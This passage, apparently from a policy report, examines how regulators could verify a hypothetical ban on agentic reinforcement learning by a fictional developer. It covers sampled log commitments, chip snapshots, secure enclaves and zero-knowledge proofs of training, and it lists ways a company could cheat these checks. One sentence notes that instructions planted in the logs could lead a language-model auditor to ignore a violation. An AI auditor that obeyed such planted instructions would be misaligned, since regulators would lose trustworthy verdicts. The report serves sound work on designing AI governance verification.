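The length of the log hardly affects the chance of catching a banned unit. If the log had a million units and 2% were banned, opening 150 would still catch a banned one about 95% of the time. But the number of openings needed rises steeply as the banned share falls, as these figures for 10,000 units show.

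| Banned units | Chance of catching one with 150 openings | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 148 |
| 20 | 26% | About 1,390 |
| 2 | 3% | About 7,760 |

Two ordinary batches would probably teach a model very little, so missing them might not matter. However, Brackwater could log its entire agentic stage as two enormous units, so the rule would have to limit the size of a unit, for example by capping its chip time.

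An inspector could also concentrate on records that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues tried this by ranking training steps by unusual changes in the reported error and the size of each update. For two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, the median audit took 49% and 67% less time than with purely random sampling. For skipped updates, which did not look suspicious, the audit took 38% longer. The developer writes the records that determine the ranking, so an inspector should always choose part of her sample at random.

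### What the inspector learns from 150 openings

Brackwater has 4,000 environments, so 150 openings would expose at most 3.75% of them. A rival that obtained those files would still have to build the rest.

Reward functions are more exposed. If a single program grades all 800 of Brackwater's database tasks, opening any one task reveals the grader for all of them.

A random sample also shows roughly what the whole run contains. If 30 of the 150 units involve database migrations, the inspector can estimate that migrations make up about 14% to 26% of Brackwater's RL, and can easily remember that estimate.

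Brackwater could give each unit its own small Merkle tree, so that it could open the reward function and the rollouts but not the optimiser settings.

### Drawing the sample fairly

Karamuk and colleagues choose the sample with a randomness beacon, a network of independent computers that publishes a new random number every three seconds. The company registers its commitment with several servers, and a number that the beacon publishes a few seconds later determines the sample. Because nobody knows the sample in advance, Brackwater can't limit it to lawful units. The public doesn't have to trust the inspector either, since anyone can check the sample afterwards. If the company fails to open a selected item, it fails the audit.

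Brackwater could try to cheat by registering many versions of the same log, with different salts, and presenting only the one whose sample missed the banned stage. A single version would escape detection about 5% of the time, but with 20 versions, at least one would escape about 63% of the time. The extra versions would take almost no time to produce, since Karamuk and colleagues' software commits to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second.

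They propose that each server accept only one commitment under a name agreed in advance. The regulator would name Brackwater's run before training and later check which commitment every server held. The company then couldn't discard an unlucky draw by claiming that a server had failed. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not too many of the beacon's operators collude.

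### False and missing records

A commitment cannot prove that the committed record is true, a limit that *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges for its own sealed logs. Before committing, Brackwater could replace its agentic units with 200 invented, lawful-looking ones, and every opening would still match the root.

The company could also leave the 200 units out of the log, and then no number of openings would reveal them. Karamuk and colleagues rely on a separate procedure to establish that the log is complete. Baker and colleagues propose checking the log against total chip use, but this might miss the gap, because a stage that used only 2% of the chip time could fall within the estimate's margin of error.

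### Shavit's chip inspections

Shavit's 2023 framework addresses both problems by collecting evidence from the chips themselves. It was an early plan for using commitments and random checks to enforce rules on AI training, and much later work builds on it. The framework adapts Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method in which a developer proves it trained a model by storing intermediate copies of the weights and letting a checker repeat parts of the run.

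The framework has three parts. At random moments, software built into each AI chip saves the weights held in the chip's memory and keeps a hash of each snapshot. The developer stores a transcript of every run, including the settings, the data in order and regular copies of the full weights. Governments keep a register of who owns each chip, so inspectors can select chips at random and check them for tampering.

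Every snapshot has to match a transcript. If Brackwater's hidden stage used 2% of its chip time, each random snapshot would have a 2% chance of coming from that stage, and 150 independent snapshots would again have a 95% chance of including at least one from it. The company would then have to produce a transcript that led to those exact weights.

Large runs are the easiest to find because they occupy the most chips. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check to have a 90% chance of catching an illegal run within a month of its end. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks a year to catch a run as large as the one that trained PaLM, a Google model from 2022. They would need about 24,000 to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, which took about an eighth as much computation.

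The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of its transcripts, and perhaps some basic figures, such as how far the weights moved between saved copies. The inspectors then choose which parts to check. The developer loads the real files into a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that is cut off from the outside world. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the chosen parts of the run, tests whether those parts comply with the rule and reports pass or fail.

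An inspector would learn much less this way than from reading 150 units, but somebody would have to build the cluster and write a program that could recognise an agentic reward. Later proposals instead involve re-running the opened parts in shielded hardware or using proofs that require no opening.

Shavit's framework still lacks a reliable way to detect forged transcripts. Researchers had already fooled the original version of Proof-of-Learning, and random variation between chips means even an honest rerun of the training won't match the original exactly. Storage is also expensive, because each saved copy of a large model can take terabytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimates it would take one to five years.

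*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a related system that already works on a smaller scale. It records every update during training and repeats a random 1% of them. On language models with up to 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, but a determined company might. The tests covered only ordinary language-model training, so they don't show how well the system would handle RL.

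### Sizes, timings and good guesses

Outsiders can learn something from a commitment even if Brackwater never opens it. Karamuk and colleagues' protocol shows the number of items and the time of registration. If Brackwater registered each batch as it finished, a rival could see when RL began and how long it lasted. A rival that also knew roughly how many chips Brackwater owned could then estimate how much compute the stage used.

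Liu and Sharma's system produces certificates that get longer as the model grows, so their length reveals the model's approximate size. The certificates also contain fingerprints of the training text that let anyone test whether a known passage was in the data. This test helps catch a developer that trained on its own exam questions, but a rival could also run thousands of public code repositories through it to find out which ones Brackwater used.

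Brackwater could hide the timings by registering everything at a fixed hour each day, and the size by adding dummy entries. But if it padded its 10,000 units to 16,384, many of the inspector's picks would be dummies. Her chance of catching the 2% stage with 150 openings would fall to about 84%, and she would need about 246 openings to get back to 95%.

The company could also register its commitments with the regulator alone. Rivals could then see the sizes and timings only by breaking into the regulator's systems, but the public would have to trust the regulator not to let Brackwater replace a commitment later.

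## Running the inspection inside a secure enclave

Shavit's plan depends on a group of computers that both Brackwater and the inspector trust. A secure enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read, could do the same job on rented hardware.

### How an enclave shows what it is running

When someone sends secrets to another company's computer, that company might look at them or run a different program from the one it promised. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how current chips deal with both risks.

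The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt all of the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the chip also disables debugging tools inside the enclave, so nobody can use them to watch or alter the program.

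Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running. An inspection of Brackwater could use it like this:

1. The inspector writes a program that searches training records. Brackwater reads it, and they agree on the program and the exact form of its answer.
2. Each side builds the program from its source code and calculates the hash it should have.
3. A cloud company starts an enclave containing the program.
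4. Each side sends the enclave a new random number. The chip signs a report that includes this number, a hash of each layer of software and a public key for the session.
5. Both sides check the signature and the hashes. The random number proves that the report is not an old one.
6. Brackwater sends its records in a form that only this enclave can decrypt. The program checks them against the commitment that the company registered earlier.
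7. The program searches the records and releases the agreed answer. The enclave then shuts down.

The second step works only if the same source code always produces an identical program. Otherwise the hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. The two sides also have to check the operating system. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report.

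Brackwater and the inspector don't have to trust the cloud company, unless they think it might conspire with the chip's manufacturer.

### Searching Brackwater's logs

Suppose Brackwater loads all 10,000 units of its RL log. The program first tests for openly agentic training by searching every scored rollout for a tool response followed by another model output, a sequence the strict rule forbids.

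This test would miss the long repair jobs that Brackwater split into single-output problems. To find those, the program reruns the reward function with only the problem and the model's output, since a lawful score depends on nothing else, and compares the result with the logged score. If the original score depended on whether later steps worked, the rerun should not reproduce it.

Brackwater could get around the second test by hiding a table of outcomes inside the reward function. It could also use a neural network trained to predict whether a long repair will succeed as the grader. The program could flag large tables and neural graders, but preference tuning often uses neural graders lawfully, so the inspector would have to find out what data each neural grader was trained on.

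Running the reward functions also means running Brackwater's code inside the enclave, where it might tamper with the verdict. Trask and colleagues faced a similar problem because a model's owner and an evaluator may both have code they want to hide. Their solution lets each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A similar list could prevent reward functions from tampering with the verdict.

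The inspector could use the same method to hide some of her tests, so that Brackwater could not design its records to pass them. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that enclaves do not automatically keep code secret, because the processor needs unencrypted code to start. But a small public program can start first and then load the secret tests from encrypted storage.

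### How the answer can leak the recipe

Any tests that Brackwater cannot read might leak proprietary information through the answer. An answer with *N* possible values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, so its format limits how much can leak.

| Form of the answer | Most it can carry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Complied" or "did not comply" | 1 bit | Almost nothing beyond the verdict |
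| Number of flagged units, from 0 to 10,000 | About 13 bits | One setting, if the program disguises it as a count |
| A yes or no for every unit | 10,000 bits | When certain kinds of task appeared in the run |
| A 200-word extract from each of 30 flagged units | 6,000 words | The tasks, tools and tests themselves |

Even a program written in good faith can leak information about the recipe. If it reported that 2,000 of the 10,000 units used a database tool, a reader would learn that databases made up exactly 20% of Brackwater's RL, while an inspector who opened 150 units by hand could only estimate the share. The running time may also reveal the approximate size of the log, unless the program always waits until a fixed time before returning its result.

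*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes controlling what leaves the enclave to limit how much an evaluator could extract. For Brackwater, that limit would have to apply to all the inspector's programs combined.

A one-bit verdict is enough if the company passes. If it fails, neither side can tell from that bit alone whether the program found a violation or made a mistake. The law could then require Brackwater to open the flagged units to a human inspector under managed access. A compliant company would reveal more than one bit only after a false alarm.

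### Trials so far

No published trial appears to have used an enclave to search a developer's RL logs. The closest project searched ordinary training data without an enclave. In it, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, worked with OpenMined, which develops software for analysing data that the analyst cannot see. EleutherAI held a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents and gave an outside evaluator a fake version with the same structure. The evaluator used the fake data to write a search program and submitted it for review. EleutherAI approved the program, ran it on the real data and returned a summary.

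The program looked for three fairly harmless microbes and viruses as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and flagged about 60 documents. The search for "subtilis", a soil bacterium, found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of those it flagged were relevant. The search for "RSV", a respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of those it flagged were relevant.

A search of Brackwater's logs would need to find only one of the 200 banned units, so it could miss 40% of them at random and still work. But the misses probably wouldn't be random, because a program that did not recognise the format in which Brackwater recorded tool calls could miss all 200. A program as imprecise as the "RSV" search would also send the human inspector mostly false alarms, each exposing part of the recipe.

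The evaluator also had no proof that EleutherAI had run the approved program on the promised data, a problem EleutherAI left for future work. An enclave can prove which program ran, and a commitment can show that the data has not changed since the developer registered it.

OpenMined first tried an enclave for AI evaluation in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test in which GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for the developer's secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the evaluator's secret data. The evaluator could see the model's entire architecture.

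In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which two evaluators tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, without seeing the model's weights or revealing their prompts to Google. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls these evaluations the first of their kind.

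The trial still required considerable trust in Google. Trask and colleagues admit that the evaluators could not inspect all of the code, because replacing Google's proprietary parts with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

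That was reasonable for a cooperative test, in which Google had little to gain from cheating. Brackwater could gain a lot by forging a clean verdict, so the company under inspection should not provide the cloud, the hidden code and the attestation service.

Attestation can also control the use of a model after training. In Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, an enclave proves to a model's owner that nobody has tampered with it, then receives the model and runs it for a customer who cannot see the weights. This provides no evidence about how the owner trained the model.

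### How much an enclave slows the work

Encryption adds overhead, and for a long time auditors had few measurements of how much. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to look inside models to find hidden risks. Tlaie later tested this kind of access in an enclave for Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results. It is a post by Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service Pour Demain used and so has an interest in the result. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips while a tool called vllm-lens copied out the model's internal signals.

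McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed inspection by 33–38%. Their detailed figures give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the higher number seems to come from another model, which they do not name. When GLM-5.1 ran without the inspection tool, the enclave slowed it by only 6.7%.

A secure enclave slows inspection because it encrypts the connection between the main processor and the AI chips. The chips themselves still calculate at nearly full speed. Software normally records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token (a word or part of a word) and replays them with a single command. The inspection tool cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately, and encryption delays every one.

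In the test on the unnamed model, running the model with the tool took about 3.5 times as long as running it normally, even without an enclave. The enclave therefore caused less of the total slowdown than the tool did. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could reduce the slowdown by using the slow method only for the parts of the model under examination.

A search of Brackwater's logs would not need these internal signals. Much of the search would be ordinary text processing, though a language model could read the records that simple rules could not classify. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working version of this, where an open-source language model inside an enclave carries out agreed commands on private data.

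If each of Brackwater's 10,000 units contains 64 rollouts of 2,000 tokens, the whole log is 1.28 billion tokens. A chip that processes 10,000 tokens a second would take about 36 hours to read it, and a 6.7% slowdown would add less than two and a half hours. That delay is tiny compared with months of work by human inspectors. But a language model could be easier to fool than a fixed set of rules, since Brackwater could plant instructions in the logs to ignore a violation.

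Newer chips may reduce the slowdown further. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared runs with and without enclave protection on Nvidia's B200 chips and found that it slowed language models by a low single-digit percentage when engineers configured the system correctly.

### Re-running parts of the training

A search cannot distinguish real rollouts from ones Brackwater invented before registering the log. A stronger check is to repeat some of the training inside the enclave and see whether the records produce the model's weights.

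*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for running inspections inside a secure enclave. It is meant for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model and want to know that the company did the work properly. The training runs at normal speed outside the enclave, on ordinary AI chips, and the company keeps enough evidence for later checks.

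A large model does not fit in the memory of a typical enclave, so AFTUNE divides training into blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive updates, such as four layers and three updates. The company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and commits to them. The customer later picks some blocks. The enclave recalculates them and compares its results with the saved ones, allowing for small rounding differences.

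Brackwater would also have to save the rollouts and scores used in each RL update. The enclave could then check that they produced the recorded change in the weights. Invented rollouts would generally fail this check, because they would have produced different weights.

A random sample might still miss the agentic stage if Brackwater hid all of it in one place. Suppose a model has 80 layers, the log covers 3,000 updates, and each block covers four layers and three updates. The run then has 20 × 1,000, or 20,000, blocks. Brackwater could run the whole stage between two recorded updates and present the resulting change in weights as one ordinary update. Only 20 blocks would then be false, and a random sample of 150 would have about a 14% chance of including at least one of them.

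However, such an update would probably change the weights by an unusually large amount, so the inspector could check the largest changes first. Brackwater could avoid this by spreading the change over many updates, but then more blocks would be false, and a random sample would be more likely to include one.

The log would also have to cover the model's whole history, from the random weights before any training to the weights of the model on sale. Jin and colleagues assume that the customer trusts the starting model, but if Brackwater's log began after pre-training, the company could have run an agentic stage before the first entry.

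AFTUNE needs an enclave only on the main processor, which helps because some AI chips lack enclave support. Google's TPUs, which both Google and Anthropic use, did not yet have it when elsiejang1 compared the options in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, so its use for RL or a complete pre-training run remains speculative.

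### Chips designed for inspection

Future AI chips could keep their own records, so that an inspector would not have to rely on the developer's log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions going in and out. Trying to open the case would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

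The guarantee processors could combine their records into a simple claim, for example that a model was trained with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors could also verify training methods and even block forbidden ones. Governments could require chips to be updated every few months, and chips that missed an update would stop working.

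A ban on agentic RL would be much harder to check this way than a limit on compute, because an AI chip performs similar arithmetic whether a score comes from one output or from thirty steps of tool use. The tools and tests usually run on ordinary computers outside the case. The guarantee processor would be most useful for showing which calculations took place, so that an enclave could compare them with Brackwater's log. If the log left out an agentic stage, some calculations would have no matching entry.

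These chips are unlikely to arrive soon. Petrie and colleagues expected the main components to be possible "in the coming years" and wanted development to begin at once. They were confident that some version would work, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses a readiness scale that allows roughly five to ten years for technology that has foundational research behind it but lacks key components, which seems to fit the secure enclave proposal. Once the technology was ready, developers would still have to replace their existing chips, because a company could otherwise do forbidden training on the old ones.

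*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several unsolved problems, including tampering by governments and leaks of trade secrets through the inspection hardware itself. But it also notes that advanced AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A requirement limited to those chips would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

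### What both sides still have to trust

Every attestation report depends on the manufacturer's word that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Only a few companies make these chips, mainly Intel and AMD for processors and Nvidia for AI chips. A national regulator might accept their word, but a Chinese inspector checking an American developer might not, because the companies are American and their government could pressure them.

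MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that avoids this problem by not requiring a chip that both sides trust. Devices attached to the network cables would record what passes between the machines, and guards and inspections would ensure that nobody had rewired them. Powerful computers would repeat the calculations, while small, simple devices would handle the hashing, the comparisons and the release of results. This would take much more physical work than renting an enclave.

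Researchers have published many attacks on enclaves, and Unmitigated Risk (2026) warns that the list grows every year. A successful attack could expose the recipe or let someone forge a clean verdict. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, so neither Brackwater nor the inspector should host the enclave. An independent data centre with good physical security would be safer, although a hostile government might still get in.

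An enclave also cannot detect a stage that Brackwater never logged, so the inspector would still need to compare the log with total chip use or repeat parts of the training.

Agreeing on the program may take more effort than running it. In the 2024 pilot, the two sides took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to prepare, approve and run a tiny test, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. After the Gemini trial, Trask and colleagues concluded that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck.

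OpenMined said in its announcement of a November event with Pour Demain that physics and economics no longer prevent deep audits. That may be true for tests of a finished model, but it is too optimistic for training records, because nobody has shown that a program can reliably recognise agentic RL in another company's logs.

If Brackwater and the inspector could not agree on a program, one of them would need the power to decide. *Attestable Audits* (2025) considers letting auditors show their code and data only to regulators. This would stop Brackwater from tailoring its logs to the tests, but Brackwater would have to trust the regulator to notice a program that leaked the company's secrets. As a compromise, a laboratory accepted by both sides could review the hidden parts.

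The regulator could save time by requiring all developers to keep their logs in one standard format. It could then write a single inspection program and test it on logs with planted violations before using it on a real company. The program should also fail any company whose records it cannot read. Otherwise, Brackwater could hide its agentic stage by storing the rollouts from that stage in a format the program can't read.

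## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a secure enclave, Brackwater and the inspector both have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. Brackwater trains the model on its own machines and produces the proof, a file that the inspector checks with mathematics alone.

### What a proof guarantees

Cryptographers call the party making a claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. Balan and colleagues list three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have:

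- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Soundness allows a small chance that a cheat will pass. In the marble version of the warhead test, that chance was about 3% after five rounds. Cryptographic proofs draw their random challenges from such a large range that a single round can make the chance negligible. Most practical systems also assume that the prover has realistic computing power and cannot break the underlying codes.

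The prover can replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of its own earlier messages (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*). The prover and verifier then don't need to exchange messages, and anyone can check the proof later.

Every statement has a public part and a private part, and the proof hides only the private part. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a citizen who proves that her income is below a public threshold of $30,000 without revealing the income itself.

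*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, defines the equivalent statement for training. The prover must prove that it has a model and a dataset matching two published commitments, and that it trained the model on that dataset with a specified algorithm. The model and dataset stay private, but the verifier receives the algorithm's specification, including the architecture, number of steps, learning rate and batch size.

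### One weight and one step

Proof systems check equations, so the prover first has to express training as additions and multiplications. Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *wx* for an input *x*, when the right answer is *y*. If training minimises half the squared error, one step changes the weight to

*w′* = *w* − *η*(*wx* − *y*)*x*

where *η* is the learning rate. With *w* = 3, *x* = 2, *y* = 10 and *η* = ¼, the model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. The step raises the weight to 5, and the model then predicts 10.

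Brackwater can write this step as four equations:

1. The prediction is *p* = *w* × *x*, or 6.
2. The error is *e* = *p* − *y*, or −4.
3. The slope is *g* = *e* × *x*, or −8.
4. The update satisfies 4 × (*w* − *w′*) = *g*, and both sides equal −8.

The equations are public, as are commitments to the old weight, the training example and the new weight, but all seven numbers (*w*, *x*, *y*, *p*, *e*, *g* and *w′*) are private.

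The inspector can check all four equations at once. For each equation, let *d* be the left side minus the right side, which should be zero. After Brackwater has committed to its numbers, she picks a random number *r*, and the company has to prove that

*d₁* + *rd₂* + *r²d₃* + *r³d₄* = 0

If any equation is false, at most three values of *r* make the sum zero. She picks *r* from about 2¹²⁸ values, so Brackwater has almost no chance of passing the check with a false equation. For example, if the company claimed that the new weight was 7, *d₄* would be 4 × (3 − 7) + 8, or −8. The sum would be −8*r³*, which is zero only if *r* is zero.

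Special commitments let the inspector test relations between hidden values without seeing them, and the prover adds random numbers to its messages so that they reveal nothing else.

Neural networks also use operations other than addition and multiplication. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover supplies the size *m* of each number *z* and a sign *s*, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The equations *z* = *m*(2*s* − 1) and *a* = *ms* then determine the output *a*. If *z* is −4, *m* is 4 and *s* is 0, so the output is 0. Further checks ensure that *m* is not negative and *s* is 0 or 1. Other systems publish a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that each of its own pairs is in the table.

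### From simple models to large ones

Most research has dealt with inference, which means using a finished model to produce an answer. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, explain why training is harder to prove. A proof of inference covers one pass through the network, but at every training step a proof of training must also cover the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, and the update itself.

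In 2023 Garg and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, a simple technique for choosing between two answers. Training on 4 GB of data took about a second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the prover could reuse for another model. The total was about 4,200 times the training time, excluding a preparatory phase that they did not time. An earlier system had run out of memory on an even simpler model with 2,000 data points.

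The zkDL system, from the same year, could prove an update to a network with 10 million weights in under a second, using batches of 64 images, while hiding the weights and the data. It gained speed by grouping similar operations from different layers and steps, regardless of the order in which training had performed them.

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took about 15 minutes per step on the image classifier VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Kaizen was much slower than zkDL, but each of its proofs also covers all earlier steps, so the verifier needs only the last proof.

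ZkAudit lets a developer prove that it trained a model on committed data, then use further proofs to answer questions about the data or weights. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues tested it on a compact image classifier in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). Proving one update for a single image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Balan and colleagues report audit costs from $108 for a copyright check to $8,456 for a much more thorough one.

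An inspector could use a system like ZkAudit to ask how many of Brackwater's fine-tuning examples came from an earlier model. However, the proof would rely on the origin recorded for each example, and a commitment cannot show that this record is true.

Later work has surpassed all of these systems in scale. *VeriLoRA* (2025) works with models of up to 13 billion weights, 1,300 times as many as zkDL's. It proves fine-tuning done with LoRA, a method that needs relatively little computation and trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The proof hides the weights and the training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one step on the largest model took about 250 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that developers can also fold proofs of individual fine-tuning steps into one certificate for a whole run.

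Nobody has done the same for the full training of a model that size. Some researchers avoid the problem by proving something about the finished model. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead shows how to prove that a model is close to the best solution for its data, which also makes the length of training irrelevant.

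These shortcuts would not help Brackwater's inspector, because a model trained with a banned agentic stage could predict the test text as well as a lawful one, and the proof would be valid for both.

### Why the recipe stays exposed

In the one-weight example, the fourth equation reveals that the learning rate is ¼. Brackwater could hide it by replacing the 4 with another committed number and proving that it lies within an agreed range. But the equations would still show which calculation the company performed. In a real network, they would reveal the architecture and the training method.

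Balan and colleagues point out that proofs of training do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the proof or the checking program contains it. The formal definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) likewise assumes that the learning algorithm and its numerical settings are public. With zkDL, the two sides agree beforehand on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimiser and the learning rates. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list as one of its two main limitations. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models built from decision trees, hides the data and the model but not the algorithm.

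This made sense for the uses researchers had in mind. A bank might want to prove it had trained a loan-approval model properly, or a company might want to show it had not stolen a rival's model. They would want to hide customer records or weights, but might not mind revealing a standard training method.

The table applies the usual division to Brackwater's recipe. The RL entries are partly judgement, because none of the tests above included RL with tools.

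| Part of the recipe | What a standard proof does with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Reveals it |
| Data mix | Hides it |
| Optimiser settings | Reveals them |
| Stage list | Reveals the stages it covers |
| Environments | Hides them if they count as data, but then does not check them |
| Reward functions | Reveals them if it covers the scoring |
| Rollout length | Reveals at least an upper limit |
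| Compute | Reveals enough to estimate it |

The reward functions are the hardest part to handle. If Brackwater treated its rollouts and their scores as private data, the proof would show that the company had updated the weights correctly for those scores, but not how it had calculated the scores. The inspector could not tell whether a score depended on one output or on a whole series of actions. If the proof also covered the scoring, the reward functions would be part of the public program, and any rival who obtained the program could copy them.

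Standard proofs are therefore poorly suited to this inspection. They hide the weights but reveal the architecture and optimiser settings, though the inspector doesn't need to see any of these. The mathematics doesn't require this disclosure, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have proposed a design that would keep the training specification private.

Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators could check proofs privately and issue certificates to developers. That would keep Brackwater's procedure from its rivals, but the inspector would still read it, so the company would need the same legal protection and limits on the inspector's job moves as in an ordinary inspection. The inspector would have stronger evidence than a log could provide, without needing to see the weights or the training examples.

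An enclave could check the proof and hide the procedure from the inspector as well. But then both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer again, and avoiding that was the main reason to use a proof.

### Exact proofs and rounded training

Proof systems use finite fields, number systems in which arithmetic is exact and the order of additions makes no difference. AI chips round their results, so the order can matter. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds their sum to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

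Zero-knowledge proofs of training usually use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores decimals as whole numbers. With a scale of 1,000, the program stores 0.37 as 370. Rounding can then erase small weight updates. A learning rate of 0.01 multiplied by a gradient of 0.04 gives 0.0004, which rounds to zero at this scale, so the weight stays the same.

A larger scale reduces the problem but slows the proof. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' tests, an eight-fold increase in the scale made proving about seven times slower. They also found rounding to the nearest value instead of always rounding down improved accuracy by up to 11%.

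If Brackwater trained its assistant on ordinary chips and then proved a fixed-point version of the run, the proof would describe a slightly different calculation. Over many steps, the fixed-point weights could drift from those of the model on sale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this gap acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove which operations the chips performed.

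Brackwater could avoid the gap by doing the original training in the proof's arithmetic, but that would be slow too. Garg and colleagues' one-second training run took about 11.5 seconds this way, not counting the time to generate the proof. Theorists are also working on proofs that accept approximate results, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

### The cost of proving a large run

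Baker and colleagues described the amount of computing these proofs require as "enormous" in early 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite their estimate that proving a training run would multiply the computing it needs by about 500,000. A run that took 4,000 chips one month would need two billion chips for a month, or 4,000 chips for about 42,000 years.

The estimate is older than VeriLoRA, and nobody has tested it on a large run. The ratio also varies greatly between systems. Balan and colleagues report that one system, VeriML, took 16.7 seconds to prove training work that normally took 1.5 seconds, but that was for a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Even if the estimate for large runs were a thousand times too high, Brackwater would still have to spend 500 times as much on the proof as on the training.

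Proofs take so much computation because the prover does cryptographic work for each ordinary calculation, and that work can be several orders of magnitude slower than the calculation itself. Many systems must also keep a record of the entire computation in memory. Kaizen's method of combining steps makes the final proof shorter, but the prover must still process every step. Liu and Sharma judge that such proofs are usually too slow to be practical and that each system tends to work only for a particular training method.

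A developer could avoid most of the computation by proving only a random sample of steps, as VeriML does. Suppose Brackwater fine-tuned a model with 13 billion weights over 10,000 steps. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving them all would take one chip about 29 days, while proving 150 would take about ten and a half hours. If the company had committed to every step beforehand, then for any given share of banned steps, the sample would be as likely to include one as 150 openings of its RL log. Sampling would reduce the computation but wouldn't make the inspection more confidential, because each proof would still reveal the training method it checked.

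## Proving that a run had no reinforcement-learning stage

Standard proofs of training expose the method because the public checking program contains it. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that moves the method into the private part of the statement. A developer could then prove facts about its recipe, such as the absence of an RL stage, without showing the inspector the recipe itself. The system has not been built, and its first version would cover only pre-training.

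### What the company fixes before training

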